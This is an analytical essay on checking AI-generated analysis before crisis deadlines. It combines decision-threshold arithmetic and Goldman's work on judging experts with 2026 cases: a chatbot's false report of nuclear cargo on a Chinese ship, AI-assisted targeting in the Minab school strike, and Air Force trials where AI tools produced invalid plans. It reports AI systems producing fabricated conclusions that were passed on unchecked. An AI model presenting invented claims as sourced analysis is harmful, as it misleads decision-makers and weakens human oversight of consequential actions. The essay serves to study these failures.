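# Verifying AI-generated analysis under crisis deadlines

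## The choice between trusting and ignoring analysis that cannot be checked in time

AI-generated analysis is an assessment, forecast or set of options that an AI system has wholly or largely produced for someone who must make a decision. Armed forces already act on it. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes how US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in 2026 because of a false report that an analyst had written with the help of AI. Verifying an analysis means finding out whether it is right without relying on its author's word, such as by going back to the records, repeating the calculation or sending someone to look. In a crisis, the deadline may arrive before anyone can finish the check, and whoever is in charge must then either act on an analysis that may be wrong or set aside one that may be right.

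Suppose a health minister receives an AI assessment at noon, based on overnight records from four hundred hospitals. It attributes a cluster of deaths to contaminated heparin, a blood thinner that surgeons and dialysis clinics need every day, and recommends an immediate recall of heparin from the factory that makes most of the country's supply. The minister's own doctors would need a week to reread the records. A laboratory can test samples in six to fourteen hours, depending on how fast couriers deliver them. If the analysis is right, each hour of waiting puts the drug into more patients. If it is wrong, a recall will needlessly stop operations and dialysis across the country, and some people will die as a result.

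The minister can err by following wrong advice, which is overreliance, or by rejecting right advice, which is underreliance. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) points out that researchers have studied underreliance less, although it can do just as much harm. It may be the more common mistake in some settings. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) measured both errors in teams that answered questions with AI help. The teams missed 3.9% of their chances to gain from right advice, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer. The two percentages have different bases, and a question-answering contest differs greatly from a drug recall, but the result is a reason not to assume that people's mistake is always to trust AI too much.

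Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong direction from the machine, from errors of omission, where a person does nothing because the machine raised no alarm. Recalling good heparin would be an error of commission. An error of omission would be harder to notice because the minister would receive no document. The minister faces both time pressure and difficult checks, which make the bias more likely according to earlier reviews summarised in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025).

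### Checking the content and judging the source

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes two options for someone who hears conflicting experts. They can try to settle the question themselves, or they can try to assess how reliable each expert is. The same options apply equally well to a single AI system. The laboratory test checks the content of the heparin analysis, while asking how often the system's earlier contamination warnings turned out to be true is a way to judge its source.

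Officials can judge a source months ahead, but they can check the content of an analysis only once it exists, which always takes time from the deadline. Judging the source, however, only tells them how reliable it is on average. A system that is right nine times in ten may be wrong today, and officials cannot tell from its record whether it is.

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. This layperson has no opinions in the field, or none worth relying on, and lacks the time, money or ability to become an expert before the decision is due. The minister is in much the same position. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence such a person might use, but doesn't claim the list is complete.

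A government that expects to face the minister's problem can consider four remedies, each of which draws on Goldman's list. It can keep a scored track record, which compares a source's past answers with what turned out to be true. It can demand legible reasoning, with steps that a reader less expert than its author can check. It can seek a second opinion from another adviser on the same question. It can also pay for assurance, which means having a system tested and documented before use so that its users need not test it themselves.

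| Goldman's evidence about an expert | What it would be in the heparin case | Remedy that relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's arguments, and how they fare against a rival's | The steps from hospital records to the factory | Legible reasoning |
| Agreement from other experts | Another AI system, or an epidemiologist, names the same cause | Second opinions |
| Appraisals by people who assess experts, including credentials | A regulator's tests of the system last year | Assurance |
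| Interests and biases | Who built the system, and what they gain from an alarm | None directly, though assurance can look for bias |
| Past track record | Earlier warnings, set against laboratory results | Scored track records; assurance also draws on them |

Goldman distinguishes direct from indirect justification for accepting an argument's conclusion. A listener has direct justification when she can see for herself that the premises are true and support the conclusion. Novices seldom can, but they may gain indirect justification from watching experts debate. If one expert rebuts every point the other makes, and the other never manages a rebuttal, the first probably knows more. Goldman treats quick, smooth answers as a far weaker sign, because a well-coached witness can produce them too. That sign is close to worthless for AI analysis, since a language model writes smoothly whether it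 is right or wrong. The minister also can't compare rival experts, because she has only one system's forty-page analysis. Legible reasoning could still give her a little direct justification. If the output lists the patients who died and the batch numbers of the heparin they received, an aide can check those details by ringing three hospitals within half an hour.

Agreement between experts is worth less than it looks, and Goldman has a short proof of why. Let H be the claim that the heparin is contaminated, and let X and Y be two advisers who both believe it. The weight of X's belief as evidence is the ratio

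P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false).

Y's agreement multiplies this by a further ratio, the probability that Y agrees with X when H is true divided by the probability that Y agrees when H is false. If Y is just as likely to agree with X when X is mistaken, that ratio is 1 and the agreement adds no evidence, however reliable Y is. For example, the minister might start at even odds that the drug is contaminated, with each system raising an alarm in 80% of real contaminations and in 20% of cases where the drug is fine. One alarm raises her estimate to 80%. A second alarm raises it to 94% if the two systems err independently, but leaves it at 80% if the second system merely reproduces the first one's output. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, grants that counting heads is often a bad idea but denies that Goldman's principle holds in general, arguing that the proof depends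 on an illegitimate assumption.

Credentials have a related weakness because, as Goldman observes, they ultimately rest on agreement with whoever does the certifying. Assurance will therefore miss any blind spot that the testers share with the system's builders. On conflicts of interest, Goldman cites research on studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Similarly, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, expect government AI systems to reflect their developers' biases even where nobody intends it, so a defence department's system might favour different options from another agency's.

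Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a novice has for judging experts. He argues that a novice can check answers in a field she does not understand because a question that is beyond a layperson at one time can be easy at another. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see. A novice who watches an expert get many such answers right can infer that the expert has real knowledge without sharing any of it. Goldman notes that a juror cannot leave the courtroom to collect the expert witnesses' past results. A minister with only an afternoon has the same problem, so someone must already have recorded how the experts performed.

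### When acting unchecked pays

All of this evidence bears on one number, the chance p that the analysis in hand is right. Let G be the gain from acting on a right analysis and L the loss from acting on a wrong one, with doing nothing as zero. Acting without a check is then worth, on average,

pG − (1 − p)L,

which is above zero only if p exceeds L/(G + L).

Suppose a justified recall would spare 100 patients serious harm, a needless one would harm 300, and the minister puts p, the probability that the recall is justified, at 0.8. This is just above the threshold of 300/400, or 0.75. On average, an immediate recall would spare a net 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20 patients harm, so it is slightly better than ignoring the assessment.

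The minister could instead wait for the laboratory's test, which passes 95% of right analyses and catches 70% of wrong ones. Out of a hundred alarms like this one, 80 are right and 76 of those pass; 20 are wrong and 6 of those also pass. Recalling only after a pass is worth 0.76 × 100 − 0.06 × 300 = 58, nearly three times the 20 from acting at once. But the test takes time, and a recall cannot help patients who have already had the drug. If G falls by 5 an hour, a check that lasts t hours is worth 58 − 3.8t, so waiting is better only if t is less than 10. She should therefore wait for a six-hour test, which gives an expected 35 patients, but not for a fourteen-hour test, which gives about 5.

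The answer depends considerably on p. G, L and the quality of the test are the same in every row of the table, and the last column gives the delay at which checking stops being better than the best choice without checking.

| Chance p that the analysis is right | Value of acting at once | Value of an instant check | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −60 | 21 | 7.4 hours |
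| 0.70 | −20 | 39.5 | 11.9 hours |
| 0.80 | 20 | 58 | 10 hours |
| 0.90 | 60 | 76.5 | 3.9 hours |
| 0.95 | 80 | 85.75 | 1.3 hours |
| 0.98 | 92 | 91.3 | none |

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) applies this reasoning to a physician who suspects a disease. The physician should withhold treatment if the probability of disease is below a lower threshold, treat without further tests if it is above an upper one, and test first if it is in between. For the heparin recall, with an instant test, the thresholds for the probability that the analysis is right are about 0.49 and 0.98. Above 0.98, the test does more harm by rejecting right analyses than good by catching wrong ones.

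So the better a system's reputation, the less a check is worth waiting for. This reasoning is sound as long as the reputation is accurate. Suppose the minister believes p is 0.95 when it is really 0.7. She will refuse to wait two hours for a test, because she calculates that only delays of up to 1.3 hours are worthwhile, and she will order a recall with a true value of −20. Waiting would have been worth about 33. Most of the danger in the model comes from that error about p, and she may not discover it from the afternoon's events.

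A good decision can still have a bad outcome. At p = 0.8, the minister who cannot get a test in time does best to recall at once, but one time in five she will have followed wrong advice. That is overreliance by definition, even though she made no mistake with the information she had. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reserves the term "appropriate reliance" for people who can tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference, not for users who simply go along with an accurate system. That standard is a good aim for training and design, but it may be impossible to meet when the deadline is too short for any check.

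### Steps that buy time

Besides a full recall or doing nothing, the minister could order warehouses to stop shipping the factory's heparin until the laboratory reports, and ask hospitals to use other stock and postpone operations that can wait. If the drug proves clean, deliveries resume the next morning. Suppose this hold does harm equivalent to 10 patients and stops G from falling. Waiting for the fourteen-hour test, which was not worthwhile without the hold, now gives 58 − 10 = 48, compared with 20 for an immediate recall. She should accept harm of up to 38 for such a hold. But if the hold only halves the hourly loss, because some wards keep using the heparin they already have, the same plan is worth 21, barely more than an immediate recall.

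Often no small, reversible step is available. Some actions, such as firing an interceptor, cannot be taken in part. Sometimes the pause itself does harm, as it would here if hospitals held half a day's stock of heparin and had no other supplier. A step that is reversible in principle may also provoke an irreversible response, because an adversary who sees forces go on alert cannot know that they are waiting for an analyst to finish a check. Repeated pauses also lose their effect, since hospitals will soon ignore a minister who freezes the heparin supply every week on a new alarm.

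A government that waits can also lose the initiative. Chivvis and Kavanagh put a group of technology and regional experts through an imagined Chinese blockade of Taiwan and offered them a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military options and explain the likely consequences. The experts wanted to know how the system worked and why it recommended what it did, and to weigh its output against the views of the people in the room. Chivvis and Kavanagh conclude that AI could slow decisions, which might leave the United States reacting one step behind its adversary. The scenario also included a fake video of Taiwan's president under arrest. Even after officials had proved such a video fake, public anger might have left them little room to use the time they had gained.

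### How far the problem is new

The dilemma is arguably overstated, because leaders have always acted on analysis that they could not check. A president who reads an intelligence summary does not re-examine the satellite photographs, and human analysts wrote the 2002 US estimate of Iraq's weapons, which was badly wrong. People also misplace their trust in software that does not use AI. Kahn and colleagues recount how a faulty accounting system at the UK Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, because people trusted the software despite substantial evidence that it was wrong. Leaders can also defer too much to a human adviser, as people fear they will to AI. One expert in the Taiwan exercise compared having an AI in the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table.

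On this view, demanding verification only from AI is a harmful double standard. If the minister sets aside a system that is right 80% of the time and follows an adviser who is right 70% of the time, she turns an expected gain of 20 patients into an expected loss of 20. The argument is incomplete, but it is right that unchecked AI analysis should be compared with whatever the official would otherwise have used, which is often unchecked too.

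AI changes the volume, speed and fluency of the analysis that arrives. If an office can check five assessments a day but receives fifty, it leaves forty-five unchecked. If each assessment has a 0.8 probability of being correct, about nine of those are wrong. Speed makes this worse. At a Washington hearing in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Taiwan exercise points towards slower decisions, but the two findings are compatible, because analysis that arrives faster than people can absorb it will either delay them while they check it or go through unchecked.

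A subtler change is that AI presents its analysis fluently. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution and was once an Air Force intelligence officer, acknowledged to Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, that there were always bad intelligence officers who never asked where their data came from. But she said AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment and much harder to see what lies behind it. The political scientist Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?*, sees a risk that leaders will get back their own assumptions "with the authority of objective analysis". Presentation can also help the reader. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) distinguishes features that make an answer easier to check, such as citations, from those that only make it look more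 authoritative or complete. Officials can ask for more of the features that make checking easier.

Human analysis is not verified either, but officials have long practice in judging human analysts. They know who was right last time, who has a department's budget to defend and who goes quiet when asked for a source. Little of that knowledge carries over to an AI system. The system is easier to judge in one respect, because a ministry can put ten thousand old questions to it in an afternoon and score the answers, which would be impractical with a human adviser. This works only if the answers were not in the system's training data.

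## Two failures of checking in the 2026 Iran war

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. That spring, a false report nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship. AI played some part in both. Its role in the ship report is fairly clear, but people still disagree about its role at Minab.

### The report on the Chinese ship

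Almost everything publicly known about the ship comes from one CNN story of 18 September 2026, for which Lillis and Cohen relied on four unnamed people who knew of the episode. Other outlets soon retold the story, but they all drew on CNN, so by Goldman's reasoning their agreement adds no support to the four people's account.

The analyst worked for Special Operations Command Pacific, which is headquartered in Hawaii, and had some intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. Schuler (2026) recounts in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the analyst used this material to query an AI chatbot. The mistake would have been easiest to catch at this point. A large ship's manifest can run to thousands of lines, so searching one with software makes sense, but the analyst could have asked which lines pointed to nuclear equipment and then read them. It is unclear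 why this did not happen. Torres (2026) reports in *Erroneous AI-Generated Military Report Nearly Leads to U.S. Action Against Chinese Vessel* that several of CNN's sources said younger analysts tend to rely on these tools uncritically, but this general remark doesn't establish why this analyst missed the error.

The chatbot's answer drew on more than the manifest. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) quotes CNN's description of how the chatbot combined open-source material with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals). The resulting answer was that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

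Mixing the material made the answer harder to check. An analyst can check a claim from a public website by opening the page, and a claim from an intercept by reading the transcript, but a sentence that merges the two may rest on either source or neither. The analyst could have queried each body of material separately to see whether any single item mentioned nuclear components, though probably no rule required it. According to Schuler, CNN found that military and intelligence organisations use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what AI produces.

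Torres writes that the analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out without further verification. A colleague could have compared the draft with the sources first. Writing the report by hand might also have worked as a check, because an author who has to state the basis for each claim may notice when there is none. As far as the accounts show, the second use of AI started from the first answer, so it improved the presentation of the claim without testing it.

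Commanders treated the report as accurate and began preparing to intercept the ship, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Anyone who received the report could have called the analyst to ask where the claim about the cargo came from, or asked another agency whether it had separate evidence. Nobody asked, perhaps because the claim was alarming, the ship was under way, and each reader could assume that someone earlier in the chain had checked it.

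In the passages of CNN's story that Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces, two sources said that armed personnel were getting ready to board. One of them and a third source said that military aircraft were already in the air. Sending up aircraft was not necessarily a mistake because, like the hold on heparin deliveries, it can keep an option open while somebody finishes a check. But if nobody was checking at that stage, the preparations only used up time that a check needed.

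Just before the planned operation, officials examined the report more closely. They found that the analyst had produced it with AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, so they called off the boarding. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". There had been enough time for a check, and under the threshold model it was well worth making, because a mistaken boarding could have led to fighting with China.

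### How the format hid the report's origin

Armed forces use standard formats so that a commander with dozens of reports to read can quickly find the main judgement in each one. Schuler notes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. A reader who sees that format is likely to infer that someone has done the usual work of collecting, comparing and editing.

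A polished report used to be better evidence that a finding was well founded, because writing one took effort and people abandoned many weak findings along the way. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that half of all findings are well founded, and that 95% of those once became polished reports, compared with 30% of the badly founded ones. A reader who knew only that a report looked finished could be 76% confident in its finding. Once software can write up any finding in a minute, 95% of the weak ones may become polished reports too, and the same reader should be only 50% confident. Real readers know more about a report than how it looks, but someone who learned to trust finished reports before AI will now trust them too much.

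To protect their sources, intelligence reports also leave out details about them. Readers are therefore used to seeing claims without their full basis, and have little reason to suspect a claim that has no basis at all.

The Pentagon's principles for responsible AI already require military systems to be traceable. Analysts could apply that principle to a report by recording where each important claim came from. Next to the claim about nuclear components in the cargo, the report might have said that a chatbot inferred it from a manifest and intercepts, and that nobody had read the originals. Commanders needed to know that this particular claim came from a chatbot, so a general label saying that AI had helped with the report would have been less useful. If most analysts use AI for formatting, most reports will have that label and readers will stop noticing it.

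### What remains unknown about the ship

CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product. That distinction may matter less than one would expect. According to Torres, a former senior official said that internal tools mostly copy commercial ones with minimal changes.

It is also unclear who re-examined the report, what prompted them or what they compared it with. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits the discovery to a special operations analyst. In the CNN passage that Slashdot reproduces, officials made the discovery while studying a report that a special operations analyst had written. The newspaper seems to have misread CNN's sentence.

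The phrase "entirely false" suggests that officials had identified the cargo and so knew the report was wrong, but it is one anonymous person's summary. They may have found only that no document or intercept supported the report, which would leave some chance that it was true.

Schuler says the Pentagon and the special operations command did not respond to CNN's requests for comment, while Raw Story says they declined to comment. Either way, there was no official version to compare with the four sources' account. The Maritime Executive adds that, according to those sources, similar errors had happened before. Nobody can calculate an error rate from this one error without knowing how many others there were and how many AI-assisted reports were correct.

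### The strike on the school in Minab

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school during morning classes. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) gives the local prosecutor's final count as 156 dead, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. Other counts differ somewhat.

US forces struck over 1,000 targets within a day of the war's start, or about one every 86 seconds, according to a Washington Post count cited by Military Times. The main software for planning such strikes is Palantir's Maven Smart System. It combines satellite images, radar and other data, as Albergotti (2026) explains in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. It can suggest targets, help staff rank them and let staff plan a strike by clicking and dragging, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes. Language models such as Anthropic's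 Claude scan and summarise documents for it.

Accounts differ on how much the software did on the first day. Military Times reports that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets. The two figures may measure different things, and neither shows how long a person spent on any one target.

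The mistake about the school was much older than the war. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, fired at coordinates from a Defense Intelligence Agency database. According to a preliminary finding that the New York Times obtained and Crust News describes, the database still listed the school as part of the Revolutionary Guard compound next door. A wall had separated the two for about a decade, and there were several chances in that time to correct the entry.

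| When | What could have revealed the school | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| From about 2016 | Satellite images showed a new wall and a separate entrance | The database entry stayed as it was |
| 2019 | An analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them | The analyst's software had no link to the target database |
| Before the war | Staff reviewed the building several times | Nobody updated the entry |
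| One or two days before the strike | Reviewers could have compared old and new images, or searched the internet | It is unclear whether anyone asked for a comparison |
| At approval | Databases held warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date | Commanders bypassed the warnings, according to three CNN sources |

A Los Angeles Times investigation, summarised by The Decoder, revealed the analyst's 2019 note. The target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and the US Government Accountability Office reported long-standing deficiencies in the system in 2020. The note therefore reached none of the people choosing targets. The images they used were seven years old, according to the New York Times.

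The last routine check depended on the same stale information. Albergotti writes that people normally look over targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and that anyone who sees an anomaly can ask for computer vision software to compare images of the site in detail. But the old image agreed with the database entry, so reviewers had little reason to ask. An optional procedure called target vetting checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it used this procedure.

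CNN's report of 7 July, relayed by Libnanews (2026), is more critical of the commanders. According to three sources, senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence about possible targets in Iran was severely out of date, and approved some strikes anyway, including the one on the school. If so, they had reason to look for something like the analyst's note, even though they did not know about it.

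Commanders can't tell from a warning about old data that a building has become a school, and they may stop paying attention to the warning if it is common. The Decoder reports that in the mid-2010s some US target data on Syria was 10 or 20 years old. If much of the Iranian list was in a similar state, commanders would have seen the same warning repeatedly. That could explain why they went ahead, but it hardly excuses them. The United States had chosen to start the war, so on the first day the military could have struck the recently checked targets first and left the others until someone had looked at new images.

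### Whether AI or people were at fault

Many people blamed AI in the first weeks. Albergotti reported in March that they were wrong, citing former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign. In this account, the compound was a deliberate target, meaning one that planners select in advance, and had probably been on a list that people had built up over decades. Human analysts missed changes in satellite images and either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. An internet search could have found the school, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can take in far more information than the existing human-run process.

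In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian drone developer said the strike had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The developer knows such systems well but wasn't in a position to know what had happened inside Central Command.

Stronger evidence came in September, when Bloomberg described an unreleased internal Pentagon review, citing officials involved in it. The review attributed the strike to flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and an overreliance on AI, according to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) mentions this and reports that David Petraeus,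 a retired US general, believes that AI helped with the targeting but that a person probably made the final decision. He did not claim to have seen the records.

These accounts could all be true. People could have put the compound on a target list years ago and never corrected the entry, and Maven could have picked it from that list and recommended it on the first day. In that case, the original error was human, but accepting the recommendation was still overreliance. Petraeus may also be right about the final decision. A person's approval shows who was responsible, but it isn't evidence that the person checked anything.

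It is harder to tell whether the missiles would have hit the school that day if the military had not used AI. Since the wrong entry was already there, a staff working by hand might well have chosen the same target. But it would have prepared fewer strikes in a day and might have put this one off, or had time to compare the images. Investigators could settle much of this from records showing who opened the target file, how long they spent on it, which images they saw, and whether Maven displayed the warnings about old data. The military did use AI that day and the missiles still hit the school, so having AI somewhere in the process was not enough to prevent the error. Albergotti's claim that AI would probably have avoided it may still be true of a system that someone has told to search the internet for schools near each target.

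Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the founding director of Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that gave the system its name, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could hardly find people to do it. He told Albergotti there was a risk of relying too much on machine outputs and cutting short human review. A shortage of experienced staff makes both failures more likely, since fewer people maintain the database and those who remain have more reason to rely on the software.

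There is still no official public finding on the cause. President Trump first blamed Iran, but by June he was saying that mistakes happen in war and that nobody had done it on purpose. The US military had not formally acknowledged responsibility by September, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. An inquiry began in March, but CNN reported in July that the standard intelligence review had not taken place. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* describes that review as delayed, while Crust News says nobody had ever ordered it.

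Members of Congress demanded the findings that month (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In October, *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold its report until after the November elections, although Bloomberg's sources said the report had been nearly finished for months. It was still unpublished on 23 October.

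In September, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. It said that the school was clearly identifiable and that the failure to update the database went beyond negligence. The State Department said it did not consider the report credible. The mission's finding concerns legal responsibility and does not establish how much of the failure was due to Maven.

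### What a check would have had to do

The analysis of the ship's cargo was invented. At Minab, the information needed to correct the error existed, but nobody used it. The two errors need different checks, and a check that works well on one could easily miss the other.

The obvious way to check the ship report was to trace its main claim back to a source, which would have shown that the manifest and the intercepts didn't support it. The case for the strike on Minab would have passed the same test, because the claim that the site was military came from an entry in the official database. A careful officer could have traced the target to that entry, confirmed that the coordinates matched and gone ahead. Only evidence from outside the database, such as a recent photograph or a web search, would have exposed the error.

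Outside evidence was easy to get at Minab but would have been much harder to get for the ship, because satellite images can't show what is inside a closed container. The surest way to identify the cargo was to board the ship, which was the action being considered. Military staff therefore need to know what kind of claim they have before they choose how to check it. For an inference about something nobody can see, they should ask what evidence supports it. For a description of a place, they should also ask when someone last looked at the place.

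More reviewers might not have helped at Minab. Staff had reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry, and people who look at the same old image tend to make the same mistake. Maven's recommendation may have added to the problem, because a commander could have taken it as another judgement in favour of the target. If it relied on the same entry, it was no more independent than the earlier reviews.

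The time available for checking also differed. Officials had perhaps hours to check the ship report, and their check was late but sufficient. The military had about ten years to notice the wall at Minab and seven to act on the analyst's note. The rush of the first day made a last check less likely, but the Pentagon had already missed the easier opportunities, most of them in peacetime.

### The Pentagon's case for speed

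The Pentagon had committed to using AI faster before either event. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth published an AI Acceleration Strategy to make the US military an "AI-first" force. Schuler says the strategy covers decision support, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes, and an effort to turn intelligence into military capability sooner. According to The Jerusalem Post, a memo announcing the strategy contained a promise to give three million military and civilian staff direct access to leading AI models at all levels of classification. Hegseth said the department would "unleash experimentation" and remove bureaucratic barriers.

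Officials defend the pace by arguing that AI can speed up battlefield decisions, such as which targets to strike and which forces to move, and that the United States must not fall behind an opponent such as China that may be using AI the same way. The error at Minab also supports their case, since people working with old databases had left a school on a target list for years. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that connecting the databases and adding more AI would reduce such errors. Software could compare every target with a public service such as Google Maps and flag the discrepancies for people to examine.

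CNN's sources worried about what happens in the meantime. One, who knows current military policy, said that the use of AI in choosing targets was growing without real guidance on how human oversight would prevent civilian deaths or friendly fire. Another said, "AI gets you to a bad idea faster." Analysts have long feared that a country relying on poor or corrupted data would make a catastrophic miscalculation. The ship report came close to causing one, although the intelligence may have been sound and the chatbot may have drawn the wrong inference from it.

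Albergotti compares military AI to self-driving cars, which still have terrible accidents but have far fewer fatal ones than human drivers. The comparison between self-driving cars and human drivers rests on counts of journeys and crashes. No comparable public record exists for AI-assisted targeting, so the claim that it makes fewer mistakes than people do is still unproven. Even if the claim is right, total harm could rise because, as Albergotti concedes, automation increases the possible number of strikes. If AI halved the rate of wrongful strikes but tripled the number of strikes, the number of wrongful strikes would rise by 50%.

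The critics have the stronger case about the ship. A second person could have quickly reviewed the report before it went out, and a department intent on removing barriers may be tempted to drop that step. The Pentagon's supporters have the stronger case about the database, because slowing the adoption of AI would not have corrected the entry for the school. The strategy also covers uses such as budgeting and supply, where errors do little harm and can be reversed. The case for moving quickly is much better there than it is for boarding ships or choosing targets.

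Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, The Yeshiva World reports. Whether that helps will depend on what information the AI is given. A model that only summarises the existing target file would repeat the file's mistakes, while one that compares the file with new images and public maps could find a school that people had missed. It would also raise false alarms, which somebody would have to investigate before the strike. Central Command could test the new checks on the target list as it stood on 27 February, which it now knows contained at least one school.

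## Air Force trials in which AI produced plans faster than people could review them

The US Air Force has published error rates for AI-assisted planning, though nobody has published one for AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war. The Air Force's figures come from a series of trials in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each trial, software companies and a team of Air Force coders had about two weeks to build AI tools for battle managers, the staff who direct aircraft and match weapons to targets during a fight.

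In the first trial, in April 2025, US and Canadian staff worked through a combat scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. According to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*, the tools made decisions seven times faster, tripled the number of valid solutions and erred about as often as people did. Some of the gain may have come from practice, because staff did the run with AI second.

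### Six thousand solutions in an hour

In DASH-2, held in July 2025, battle managers had to choose the best available weapon system to destroy an identified target. One battle manager explained in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) that a single solution may need weapons on two aircraft, a data link and a third aircraft to gather intelligence. The scenarios also included Navy destroyers, Army missile defences and space systems, and one participant said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' equipment. The AI tools gave battle managers a ranked list of options, often with reasons.

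Human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three courses of action (worked-out options for carrying out a military task), while the AI tools produced 10 in about eight seconds. Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team behind the trials, gave reporters these figures. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) converts them to a 400-fold difference in plans per minute. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, told DefenseScoop that the machines were 16 times faster, so the two officers were probably measuring different things. He added that two companies' tools had each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem.

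Some of the plans would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, General Claude gave the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor proposed for a target under cloud. He said two weeks had been too short to build in checks. Breaking Defense points out that subtle errors like this are harder to catch than blatant ones and take more expertise to correct.

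The Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), is more positive and reports that the software was about as accurate as people. That is compatible with General Claude's warning, because a tool that makes errors at the same rate as people but produces thirty times as many plans also produces thirty times as many bad ones.

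The same account mentions a tool for which a single adjustment would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%, so one fault must have caused at least two thirds of the bad ones. A reviewer checking recommendations one by one would have met the same mistake repeatedly, when recognising it as a software fault could have allowed it to be removed from all of them at once.

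### The best tool against people in DASH-3

In DASH-3, held that autumn, people and AI tools produced complete courses of action. Some problems were standard Air Force work, such as planning an airstrike or rerouting aircraft from a damaged base, while others were more unusual, such as protecting a disabled Navy vessel that was adrift. The official account, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that people took about 19 minutes and that 48% of their options were "viable and tactically valid". The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's options met that standard.

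Ohlund listed several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The Air Force deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training and gave them an hour. One junior participant had no experience of electronic warfare. The organisers used unclassified approximations of battle managers' usual networks and data so that companies could take part. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, and people forgot or misremembered much of the material under pressure.

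These conditions were hard on people, but a real crisis may well involve an unfamiliar problem and too much to read. The 48% figure is therefore perhaps a fair estimate of how battle managers would do in such a crisis, though it is a poor estimate of how they do on routine work.

A more serious caveat is that the company with the best tool had standardised all the data, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. In a crisis, somebody would have to do that work before the deadline, on documents that might still be changing. The 97% is also the best tool's score, compared with a figure for people in general, and the Air Force did not give the other tools' scores alongside it.

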